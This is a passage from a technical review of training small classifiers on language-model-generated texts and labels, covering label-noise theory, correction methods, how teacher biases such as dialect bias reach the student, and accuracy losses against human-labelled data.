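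When texts are ambiguous, fewer teacher mistakes are enough to change the best answer. Suppose a group of complaints about missing money are so alike that the student can't tell them apart, and 70% concern failed top-ups while 30% concern reversed ones. If the teacher mislabels 30% of the failed top-ups as reversed and makes no mistakes in the other direction, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the group is labelled "failed". The best answer according to the labels is now "reversed", even though the teacher labelled most texts of each class correctly. This follows from a general condition that Cannings and colleagues derived for two classes, which gets stricter as the true probabilities approach 50%.

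The student can't detect the teacher's mistakes from the labels alone. If 70% of the card queries in a set are labelled "lost card", the teacher could be wrong 70% of the time or right 70% of the time, and the training data would be the same. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems, noisy labels don't determine the best classifier if the noise is unknown. Finding that classifier requires something more, such as gold labels or an assumption about how the teacher errs.

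### The error that more data cannot remove

Lu and Smith split the student's expected error into two parts. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R), which is the average of log(P/R) under P and is zero only when the two distributions match. With P for the true label probabilities, P_S for the teacher's and P̂ for the student's, they wrote:

E[KL(P‖P̂)] ≈ KL(P‖P_S) + E[KL(P_S‖P̂)]

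A student's error has two parts. The first is the gap between the teacher and the truth, which remains however much teacher-labelled data the student trains on. The second is estimation error, the student's failure to match its teacher exactly, which shrinks as the training set grows. This explains why students trained on teacher labels can stop improving early, as Lu and Smith observed in their experiments.

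However, the first part limits how good the student's probabilities can be, not necessarily how many answers it gets right. In the card example, the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 on 14% of queries, so KL(P‖P_S) is 0.14 × (−ln 0.3), or about 0.17. With errors scattered over 10% of all texts, it is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Both gaps are permanent, yet the first student ends up with 14% of its answers wrong and the second with none. A nonzero KL(P‖P_S) is therefore not enough to predict a plateau in accuracy, which also requires the teacher to give some kind of text a wrong label more often than the correct one.

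The formula is approximate because its second term averages over P_S instead of P. The difference between the approximate and exact values is largest where the teacher is most wrong. Suppose the student's probability for the correct label on a card query varies between 0.2 and 0.4 around the teacher's 0.3. The approximate formula gives an average increase in loss of 0.025 from this variation, but the exact increase is 0.059.

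This gives some support to Lu and Smith's suggestion that small fluctuations in the data do more damage where the teacher is far from the truth. It doesn't prove that this is why their students' predictions varied so much between training runs, as they suggested. In the card example, the student answers "lost card" whether its probability for the correct label is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Answers change most easily when two labels are nearly tied, which can happen whether or not the teacher is badly wrong. The expectation in the formula also covers only the choice of training sample, while runs can differ in their starting weights and the order of the texts. Lu and Smith acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of the variance.

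### What a language model's errors look like

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared a language model's errors with several artificial kinds. (This is a different group from the one that created ZeroGen.) They used a SemEval dataset in which the classifier must decide how two nouns in a sentence are related, choosing among nine relations such as cause and effect or content and container. Llama-3-70B labelled the real training sentences, and the researchers compared its confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class received each label, with matrices for symmetric noise and three other kinds:

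- Asymmetric noise always moves a label to one particular neighbouring class.
- Instance-dependent noise changes a label with a probability that depends on the features of the text.
- Real-world noise comes from 164 labelling rules written by experts, with a majority vote deciding each label.

About half the labels were wrong in every set except the real-world one, where 16% were wrong. The artificial noise gave each class roughly the same error rate. Llama's error rate varied a lot from class to class, and it tended to mix up related classes, as the experts' rules did. The pattern was similar when the prompt included examples and when GPT-4 did the labelling. If different teachers make the same mistakes, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence that a label is right.

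This comparison is based on inspecting matrices for one small dataset, but *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a network of research papers. A language model's errors tended to put papers in specific classes, and were spread more unevenly across classes than the artificial noise that depended on a paper's features or links.

The students' accuracy is more informative than the matrices. Ye and colleagues trained BERT on each set of labels and tested it on gold labels, averaging over five runs. The last column shows the results with their correction method, SiDyP.

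| Source of errors in the SemEval labels | Training labels correct | BERT's accuracy | Accuracy with SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 50% | 65.1% | 74.3% |
| Instance-dependent noise | 50% | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples in the prompt | 51% | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Asymmetric noise | 50% | 41.0% | 59.6% |
| Experts' labelling rules | 84% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

With symmetric noise, the correct label appeared on 50% of the texts in a class and each wrong one on about 6%. BERT averaged out many of the errors and ended up 15 points more accurate than its training labels. Asymmetric noise made one wrong label as common as the correct one, and BERT ended up 9 points less accurate than its labels. When trained on Llama's labels, BERT was about as accurate as the labels themselves. This result falls between the other two, which suggests that the student averages out some of the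 teacher's errors and copies or amplifies others.

Two tables in the paper's appendix give a "noise ratio" for each labelled training set, but the figures are almost certainly the share of correct labels. For the two-class task of spotting financial forecasts, the ratio is 91.7%. If 91.7% of the labels had been wrong, BERT would have learned to give the opposite answer nearly every time, but it scored 90.5%. The researchers also set their method's error-rate estimate to 10% for this task. When they gave random labels to the few newsgroup posts that Llama had failed to label, the "noise ratio" rose slightly, as a share of correct labels would. GPT-4o's listed 60.6% on SemEval therefore means that about 39% of its labels were wrong.

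### Correcting the student's predictions

SiDyP leaves the student's training labels as they are and corrects its predictions afterwards. If ỹ is the label the teacher would give a text and y is the true one, then:

P(y|x) = Σ_ỹ P(ỹ|x)P(y|ỹ, x)

A BERT model trained on the teacher's labels estimates P(ỹ|x), and a second model estimates P(y|ỹ, x), the probability that each class is correct given the text and the teacher's label. Suppose BERT predicts that the teacher would label a query "lost card" with probability 0.7 and "card arrival" with probability 0.3. If the second model estimates that the correct class for such queries is "card arrival" 80% of the time when the teacher's label is "lost card", and always when the teacher's label is "card arrival", the corrected probability of "card arrival" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86.

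The difficulty is learning those corrections without gold labels. Ye and colleagues did it in stages:

1. They trained BERT on the teacher's labels and recorded how each text's embedding moved during training. Mislabelled texts tend to stay further from the other texts with their assigned label and to move around more, so the researchers set aside the most suspicious share.
2. For every text, they looked up the nearest trusted texts and used their labels as candidates. If one candidate was dominant, they kept it alone. Otherwise, they kept two or more, with weights.
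3. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild a label from random noise in small steps, using the teacher's label and the recorded embeddings as clues. It started with the texts that had one clear candidate. For the others, a candidate gained weight each time the model predicted it.

SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 7.2 points when the teacher's prompt contained no examples and 7.3 when it did. Five of the eight sets behind the first average were versions of SemEval, where the gains were largest. On the other three tasks, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.6% for financial forecasts, from 80.6% to 84.8% for types of question, and from 71.2% to 72.7% for newsgroup posts, where Llama itself scored 74.0%. DyGen, an older method that also uses the recorded embeddings, accounts for much of the SemEval gain. With Llama's labels, DyGen raised BERT from 51.6% to 60.9%, and SiDyP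 added another 3.4 points.

SiDyP needs a reasonable estimate of the teacher's error rate, which in practice means checking some labels by hand. It also assumes that texts of the same class lie close together and that most of the trusted ones have the right label. If the teacher labels nearly all the queries about a new card "lost card", a query's nearest neighbours will mostly have the same wrong label, so SiDyP can't use them to correct it.

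### How a student can beat its teacher

A student can only improve on its teacher by using information that the teacher's individual labels don't contain. The simplest way to get that information is to average over similar texts. A teacher may label "where's my card" and "where is my new card" differently, while the student treats the two alike and gives both the label that is more common among similar texts. In nine of ten comparisons on SemEval, Ye and colleagues' uncorrected student scored higher than the language model that labelled its data.

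The student's own pretraining can help too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studied strong students with weaker teachers and concluded that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose the teacher often mislabels misspelled queries. If the student's representation puts "were is my crad" close to the correctly spelled version, the student can't easily learn a different label for the misspelling, because it would also get some correctly spelled queries wrong and its loss would rise. The same process can also help the student classify texts that the teacher was too unsure to label.

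Whether an error is systematic depends partly on the student. If a phrase such as "locate my card" triggers the teacher's mistake, a student that can detect the phrase can learn the mistake as a rule. If the student can't detect the trigger, the mistakes act like random noise and tend to average out. A more capable student could copy an error that a simpler one would average out.

Real seed examples with gold labels add information from outside the teacher, but the teacher's errors can easily outnumber them. Suppose a training set contains 100 generated queries about new cards, 70 labelled "lost card" and 30 labelled correctly. It would take more than 40 gold examples of the same kind of query to make the correct label more common. With only ten, each would need more than four times the weight of a generated example.

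If the teacher consistently mislabels a kind of text that the student can recognise, and no gold examples contradict those labels, the student reaches its lowest training loss by copying the mistake.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how the arrangement of label errors affects Laya, a student classifier built on ModernBERT with about 395 million parameters. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training texts for tasks such as routing support tickets, then labelled each one without the intended answer in its input. Khan and Misri kept only the texts whose label matched the intended answer. They then deliberately changed some of the training labels and compared Laya with a much simpler classifier that counts words and character sequences.

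| Errors added to the training labels | Laya's accuracy | Word-counting classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, scattered | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, scattered | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, scattered | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, each class to its most confusable option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

At a 20% error rate, errors that always went to the most confusable option lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from scattered errors. Each of Laya's results with label errors comes from a single training run, and the true drop from 10% scattered errors could be as large as 1.7 points. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at mistakes on the test texts, which may exaggerate the harm from those errors. Qwen also wrote the test texts and their labels, so these scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than with people.

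With unlimited data, neither kind of error should in theory do lasting harm at a rate of 20%, because the correct label is still well ahead. The student had only 2,818 texts. When the wrong labels all go to one option, the student has to tell an 80% label from a 20% one, and on texts that were already ambiguous the correct label can lose its lead. More data did reduce the harm from scattered errors. At a rate of 20%, the loss was 5.6 points with half the texts and 3.4 points with all of them.

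The noise also lowered Laya's confidence. When a text's class is clear, the formula for symmetric noise predicts that the student's probability for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − η. Laya's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 24.3 points below it with 40% scattered errors. Part of this drop may come from a later step that adjusts the probabilities, which also used noisy labels. A builder who sends low-confidence messages to a person should set the threshold using gold labels.

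Older experiments on human-labelled text show a similar pattern, though the size of the effect depends on the task. *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports results for BERT trained on newsgroup posts in 20 classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. BERT scored 71.7% when the errors were scattered across classes and 59.7% when they put posts in similar classes. On AG News, which has four classes, the gap was only 2 points, and at a 20% error rate scattered errors lowered the score slightly more.

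With two classes, every error goes to the same wrong label, so the student can tolerate fewer errors. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, randomly flipped labels on positive and negative Yelp reviews. The accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, fell from 94.4% with clean labels to 90.7% with 20% flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%. GPT-2 was more accurate with 30% flipped, at 88.8%, but fell to 75.5% with 40%.

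One result fits the simple majority rule less well. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, Tsymbalov (2025) took about 250 intents from a company's Russian-language support chat and replaced varying shares of the labels with the most similar intent. If every replacement were wrong and each intent always had the same substitute, accuracy should collapse once half the labels had changed. Instead, it fell gradually until about 70% had changed, then dropped quickly. Tsymbalov suggests that some texts fitted both intents and that some replacements corrected earlier human mistakes. Deleting the same share of examples hurt accuracy more than relabelling them, probably because it left too few examples of rare intents.

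Injected errors only approximate a teacher's real ones, so Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label their 1,065 test texts. It disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. Of the 33 disagreements where the student had to choose among named options, 16 involved the most confusable option, compared with about 9 expected by chance. If 3.5% of the training labels were also wrong, linear interpolation between their results implies that the student would lose 0.1 points from scattered errors or 1.3 points from confusable ones.

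## How the teacher's social and stylistic biases reach the classifier

A teacher's social bias can be a systematic error that the student copies, because it recurs on texts by or about the same people. It can reach the student through the texts as well as the labels. The teacher may leave some groups, places or styles out of the texts it writes. It may label equivalent texts differently depending on who seems to have written them. A harmless feature may also appear with one label so regularly that the student uses it as a shortcut.

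### Missing groups, places and styles

A student learns little about people who hardly appear in its training texts, and it may learn rules that work against them. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers write in a regional dialect, but only 1% of the teacher's texts do. The student could learn a rule that gets an extra 1% of standard messages right and an extra 40% of dialect messages wrong. On real traffic, the rule would gain 0.9 points of accuracy from standard messages and lose 4 from dialect messages, so training on real messages would tend to reject it. On the generated texts, it gains 0.99 points and loses 0.4, so the student adopts the rule, and its accuracy on held-back generated texts rises.

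Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of such a gap in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, write news articles on 26 topics from the New York Times. The plain prompt told the model to act as a news writer and gave it only the topic. A classifier put 68% of the resulting articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so part of this skew reflects the newspaper. But generated tennis articles were more often about Oceania than North America, while the reverse was true of real ones.

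The paper's remedy, AttrPrompt, adds randomly chosen attributes to each prompt. The researchers asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a news article and what values they could take, then picked the best suggestions. Each prompt specified a subtopic, a length, a writing style and one of six regions of the world, which gave 600 combinations per topic. ChatGPT checked the subtopics against the five most similar topics, and the researchers dropped any subtopic that could belong to more than one topic, such as "Effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies", which fits both "economy" and "international business".

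AttrPrompt spread the articles fairly evenly across the regions. A BERT student trained on them classified 81.3% of real articles correctly, compared with 75.5% for one trained on the same number of plain-prompt articles. When AttrPrompt was run without the check on subtopics, the student's accuracy was 80.4%. On product reviews, Reddit posts and technical questions, AttrPrompt outperformed the plain prompt by 6 to 10 points.

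Regional balance may have had little to do with the gain. All the attributes varied together, and an even spread across regions is less like the real newspaper than the skewed set was. More variety of any kind could explain the improvement. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute and let the others vary, accuracy usually fell, and it fell further when they fixed them all. Overall accuracy on a test set dominated by North America is also a poor measure of how well the student handles articles about Africa.

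Forcing variety can produce odd texts. The paper's real examples of "federal budget" articles concern Detroit's debts and the finances of the US Postal Service. The plain prompt produced three announcements from Washington, and AttrPrompt produced articles about the federal budgets of Germany, Mexico and Japan, although Japan isn't a federation. AttrPrompt changed the vocabulary much less than the locations. Its set contained 21,400 different words, compared with 20,600 in the plain-prompt set and 70,800 in the real articles.

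In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated training data for hate-speech classifiers by having language models write as 2,285 speakers, using a short description of each. With GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, the average cosine distance between texts (one minus their cosine similarity) rose from 0.42 to 0.58 when the prompt included a speaker description.

Dialect may be harder to add than new places or speakers. African American English has its own consistent grammar, which includes double negatives such as "ain't nobody". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English, and double negatives were among the strongest triggers of this preference. The study did not test how models write training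 sets, but it suggests that a few seed examples in a dialect may not produce many more texts in it, so a builder should check how much dialect the generated set contains.

### Different labels for equivalent texts

When a teacher labels existing texts, instead of generating texts for labels given in the prompt, its judgement of the writer can influence the label. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, measured this with 35 pairs of short texts that had the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the texts.

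On average, the models labelled the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often and its writer hireable 31 points less often. They labelled that version angry 15 points more often and toxic 9 points more often. All 19 models showed the gaps in professionalism, hireability and anger, and 18 showed the gap in toxicity.

A student can widen or narrow such a gap, because it tends to learn the most common label for each kind of text. Suppose the teacher labels 90% of standard texts and 13% of dialect texts as professional. If the student recognises the dialect and finds no other useful clue, it will label all of the standard texts and none of the dialect texts as professional, which widens the gap from 77 percentage points to 100.

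For toxicity, the student's bias depends on which texts the teacher gets wrong. Suppose the teacher flags 5% of harmless standard messages and 14% of harmless dialect messages. If these mistakes are random within each dialect, a student with enough data flags no harmless messages in either. But if nearly all the mistakes on dialect messages fall on the 15% that contain a double negative, the student learns to flag all of those while still flagging no harmless standard messages, and the gap grows from 9 points to 15.

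Törnberg argues that the lower ratings of professional tone have no linguistic basis. Some readers would reply that "professional" partly means "in standard English", and human annotators might label the texts the same way. The gaps in anger and toxicity are harder to defend. But the study used few texts, and it added dialect features from a published inventory instead of collecting messages from speakers, so the size of the gaps may differ on real messages.

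Names had much weaker effects than dialect. In otherwise identical biographies, the models called people with names common among Black Americans self-disciplined 6 points less often than people with names common among white Americans. But all 19 models rated people with the Black-associated names slightly more hireable, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. A builder who swaps the names in a few texts and finds no penalty has therefore learned little about dialect bias.

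Zhang and colleagues labelled a text as hate speech when at least four of six models agreed, but a vote doesn't remove a bias that the models share. Two of the six, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also in Törnberg's study, where nearly every model leaned the same way.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on four datasets with those of human annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. The group that the models agreed with most varied from one dataset to another, which suggests that they don't consistently favour one group's labels. This result doesn't rule out a consistent bias based on the apparent writer of a text, which is what Törnberg's comparison concerns. A model could agree equally with Black and white annotators overall and still treat two dialects differently.

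### Harmless features that become shortcuts

Suppose a teacher writes 100 articles for each of 26 news topics, and "Washington" appears in 90 of the federal budget articles and 10 of the 2,500 others. The word is 225 times as common in budget articles as in the rest, and an article that contains it is about the budget 90% of the time. Suppose also that in real news "Washington" appears in 60% of budget articles and 15% of the rest. The ratio is then only 4, and if the topics are still equally common, an article that contains the word is about the budget 14% of the time. A student that relies on the word will label many articles on other topics as budget articles, even though every training label was right.

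When asked for angry complaints, a teacher may write most of them in a dialect, while writing its polite enquiries in standard English. The student can then learn to associate that dialect with anger.

Generated hate speech can exaggerate the link between particular words and the "hate" label. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), which used GPT-2 to write extra training tweets for BERT, found that hateful terms usually appeared only a few times in the original data but many more times in the generated tweets. The paper treats this as an advantage because it gives the student clearer statistics to learn from, and detection of hate speech did improve. But the same statistics could lead a student to flag someone who quotes an insult to object to it, and they help little with sarcasm or hatred expressed in ordinary words.

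Using several teachers can create another shortcut. In *PersonaHate*, eight models wrote the texts, and the six judges labelled about 4% of the texts from the three commercial models as hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the five open models. The researchers then built a training set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. If they drew at random within each class, about 80% of the commercial models' texts in that set would be harmless. A student that recognised those models' style could use it as evidence that a text was harmless. Balancing the classes separately for each teacher would remove this clue.

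Zhang and colleagues balanced the numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts about each of 34 groups, such as Muslims or women. Without that step, a classifier could learn to treat a group's name as a clue. If 900 of 1,000 training texts that mention a group are hateful, guessing "hateful" whenever the name appears would be right for 90% of those texts, compared with 50% if the labels were balanced.

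### An experiment with deliberately biased data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) coined the term "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They prompted a model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, for texts likely to contain a bias, mixed these with real ones, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. They set the biased share at 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

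The researchers used six kinds of prompt to produce different biases. Three were "contextual" and asked for a text by or about one person. The other three were "contrastive" and made the model choose between people from different groups, for example by asking for a biography of the more outstanding of two engineers. In each set of three, one kind stated a single trait (a woman), one stated several (a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture), and one only hinted at traits through a name such as João.

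One gender task was to identify a person's profession from a biography. Adding biased biographies to the training set raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, for every kind of bias and every proportion of biased texts tested. The most harmful biographies came from contrastive prompts that stated traits openly and contextual prompts that only hinted at them. The training set stayed at 3,600 texts, so making half of them biased also halved the number of real biographies, which may account for some of the harm.

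When the prompt didn't mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, yet accuracy on women's biographies still fell. A shortage of women in the generated data therefore can't explain the drop. Li and colleagues suspect that imbalances in Llama's original training are responsible. A builder who only counts how often each group appears could miss the problem.

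Recommended salaries rose for both sexes after training on the biased data, but generally more for men. When the researchers replaced half of a set of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones, GPT-4o-mini instead recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. They think its safety training may have made it favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. The direction of an inherited bias therefore can't be assumed from the prompt or from another model's results.

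For the cultural tasks, Llama answered opinion-survey questions as someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on 16 datasets. On tasks they considered indirectly related to bias, such as detecting spam, vulgar language and hate speech, biased shares of 10% and 20% generally improved macro-F1. They suggest that the extra answers helped the model with cultural nuance in general. On directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, even small shares lowered macro-F1, and larger ones lowered it further. The division between these tasks is debatable, since misogyny detection and hate-speech detection overlap.

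In another experiment, the researchers repeated the process over several rounds, each time mixing fresh real biographies with an equal number of generated ones. As the rounds went on, the gender gap in recommended salaries widened, and accuracy at identifying professions fell for both men and women.

They tried three remedies:

- **A warning** placed before each generated text told the model that the text might contain bias. It worked best on simple tasks and did more for gender bias than for cultural bias.
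- **Masking** replaced words that identify a group, such as "Arabic", with a blank. It helped most when the biased share was 5% and when the bias was openly stated.
- **An added loss term** pulled the embeddings of generated texts towards those of real ones. It worked better on classification than on detailed writing tasks, and better at shares of 5% and 10%.

If φ is the embedding of a training example, the added loss is the squared difference between its averages over the real and generated data:

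L_align = (E_real[φ] − E_generated[φ])²

No remedy worked across all the tasks and kinds of bias. The warning seems least likely to help a small classifier, because it depends on the model's ability to process the sentence and adjust its output. Masking is easy to apply to any student's training data, but it doesn't change dialect. The added loss can also be used with a small student, but two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still differ in spread or in how they represent a small group.

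These results are weak evidence about the classifiers a bank or a forum would build. Li and colleagues prompted for bias on purpose, whereas a builder normally wants to avoid it. Their students were also language models with billions of parameters, and each usually learned from a mixture of real texts and texts it had written.

Bias may pass more easily to a student that shares its teacher's base model. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that innocuous-looking stories and code from a deliberately biased teacher can pass a targeted stereotype to the language model trained on them. Transfer was weaker and inconsistent when the student had a different base model. Mistral-7B's bias score rose by 19.3 points after training on text from its own model family and by 6.6 after training on text from Llama. OLMo-2-7B's score rose by 13.5 points with its own family's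 text and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The study didn't test BERT-type classifiers, which normally have a different base model from their teacher.

### Evidence from small classifiers

There is little direct evidence on small students, and no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a small classifier on a language model's labels and then compares its mistakes across the writers' dialects. Lu and Smith warn that their BERT students' weakness on rare classes could amplify existing biases, though rare classes are not the same as social groups.

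Small classifiers can have a dialect bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely available toxicity classifier, on large samples of text in two dialects. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. The texts weren't matched pairs, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes the same association between African American English and higher toxicity scores in older systems, and notes that Black authors' speech is suppressed more often than other authors' as a result. Toxic-bert learned from human labels, so replacing a language model's labels with human ones doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

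The closest experiment on generated data compares classifier performance across the groups that posts are about. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli trained DeBERTa classifiers, which are similar to BERT, on 1,000 real social media posts plus up to 30,000 generated ones. The table shows F1 for the "hate" class on real posts, as a percentage averaged over five runs. For the last column, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the extra posts after seeing three real examples about the same group.

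| Group the post is about | Real posts only | Real posts repeated | Random word edits | Llama's posts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| Race | 69.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Origin | 49.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Sexuality | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| Religion | 48.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| Disability | 69.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| Age | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
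| Gap between best and worst | 27.1 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.3 |

Llama's posts helped with every group and narrowed the gap by about 5 points. Most of that improvement doesn't seem to require a language model, since repeating the same 1,000 posts narrowed the gap by 4 points. EDA, the program that makes random word edits, did slightly better than Llama for every group except age. Scores for some groups varied by several points between runs, so the small differences between columns mean little.

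Telling the teacher which group to write about improved the student's score for all seven groups with the basic version of Llama, but for only two, and by less than a point, with the version trained to follow instructions. Filtering may have limited the benefit. Casula and Tonelli discarded generated posts when a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts disagreed with the requested label. That classifier was weak on posts about religion and origin, so it may have rejected some of the examples the student most needed.

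*PersonaHate* also reports scores by group for the small language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B. After the model was trained on about 67,000 generated texts covering 34 groups, its F1 on 12 groups it had originally handled badly ranged from 67.1 for texts about Asian people to 87.9 for texts about immigrants. Language models also wrote the test texts, and a DeBERTa student trained on the same data scored 88.9 on that test but 71 to 79 on three sets of human-written posts, so the group scores would probably be lower on real posts.

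Covering more groups helped the student overall, though less than the headline comparison suggests. Qwen averaged 55.6 when trained on roughly 2,000 texts about only the group in question and 79.9 when trained on the full set, which was more than 30 times as large. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on 10,000 texts from one teacher. Increasing the number of groups from 5 to 34 raised its average F1 from 72.4 to 74.7. (The paper's text gives a larger gain, but the scores on the individual benchmarks support this one.) Keeping 5 groups but using eight teachers raised it from 72.4 to 76.4.

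## How much performance is lost against human-labelled data

Published estimates of the loss range from zero to about 40 points, and in some studies the student trained on a teacher's data does better than one trained on human-labelled data. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. For example, a BERT student trained on movie reviews that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote after seeing real ones had a macro-F1 of 81.1% on real IMDB reviews. That was 6.5 points below BERT trained on an equal number of real reviews (87.6%), 3.7 points above BERT trained on only the real reviews used as seed examples (77.4%), and 1.7 points below GPT-3.5-turbo when it classified reviews itself (82.8%).

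All four scores come from the 2023 study by Li and colleagues. (A different Li led the work on bias inheritance.)

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing a classifier trained on generated text with one trained on the same amount of human-labelled data shows how useful a generated example is relative to a real one. This is the strictest test, but people who generate training data with a language model usually don't have that much human-labelled data. A classifier trained on the few real examples they already have is the better baseline for deciding whether to generate any data. The language model's own score matters for deciding whether to train a small classifier at all, since they could use the large model directly at a higher running cost.

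A classifier trained on a language model's labels can score well above one trained on a few human-labelled examples and still be poor. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, trained ModernBERT on a small human-labelled set and got an average macro-F1 of 25.5%. Training on a GPT model's labels for 48,389 more texts raised the score by almost 10 points to 35.2%, which is still too low for most builders to use.

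Comparing classifiers trained on equal amounts of data can also understate the performance a language model's labels can deliver on a given budget, because they cost much less than human labels. For the price of 4,000 human labels, a builder may be able to buy 40,000 from a language model.

### GPT-3.5 on ten tasks

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write 3,000 texts per class for ten tasks, with and without seed examples, and trained BERT and RoBERTa on them. They cut the larger of the real and generated sets to the size of the smaller and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows BERT's macro-F1 as a percentage. Tasks are ordered from most objective to most subjective, as judged by crowd workers, with ties between some neighbouring tasks.

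| Task | Real data, equal size | Generated, no seed examples | Generated, with seed examples | Seed examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Relations between entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| IMDB reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| SMS spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 98.2 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 | 67.3 |
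| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 76.1 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 94.8 |

Without seed examples, classifiers trained on generated text scored 6 points lower on news topics and 41 points lower on humour than those trained on human-labelled data. Seed examples narrowed the gap on every task except IMDB, and on irony, classifiers trained on generated tweets scored 9 points higher than those trained on real ones. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are suited to writing ironic tweets because it is a creative task with few formal rules.

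The last column shows that BERT did better on seven of the ten tasks with the seed examples alone than with the texts that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from them. The seed examples were a tenth of the real training data, or about 200 texts on the smallest task, so a builder with ten per class would be in a weaker position. Training on both beat the seed examples alone on five tasks, by 1 to 14 points, and made little difference on most of the others.

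To rank the tasks by subjectivity, the researchers showed crowd workers two tasks at a time and asked which was more objective, meaning that a person could classify a text from clear features without personal interpretation. Fifty-four workers made 540 judgements, an average of 12 for each of the 45 pairs. An algorithm then found an order consistent with the majority view on each pair. Where the majority views formed a loop, such as A being more subjective than B, B than C, and C than A, the researchers treated the tasks in it as equally subjective.

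Subjectivity also seemed to matter within a task. Several workers labelled each text in a sample of the test data. On eight tasks, the student trained without seed examples became more accurate as the researchers restricted the sample to texts with higher agreement between workers. The exceptions were sarcasm and financial sentiment, where accuracy was low regardless of agreement. Students trained on real data generally also became more accurate as agreement rose, but by less.

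Subjectivity may not explain the largest losses. Workers labelling the humour and sarcasm texts barely agreed more than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 and 0.01 respectively (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet BERT trained on real data scored 97.0% and 89.9%, so it must have used something in the texts that the workers didn't. In the sarcasm dataset, every sarcastic headline comes from The Onion and every other headline from HuffPost, so a classifier trained on real headlines can learn the two outlets' house styles. GPT-3.5-turbo was asked for sarcastic headlines without being shown any, so nothing prompted it to reproduce those styles. Part of the 39-point loss on sarcasm may therefore come from losing a shortcut that works only on this dataset.

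Generated texts were also less varied than real ones. The gap was larger on the subjective tasks by one measure, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour.

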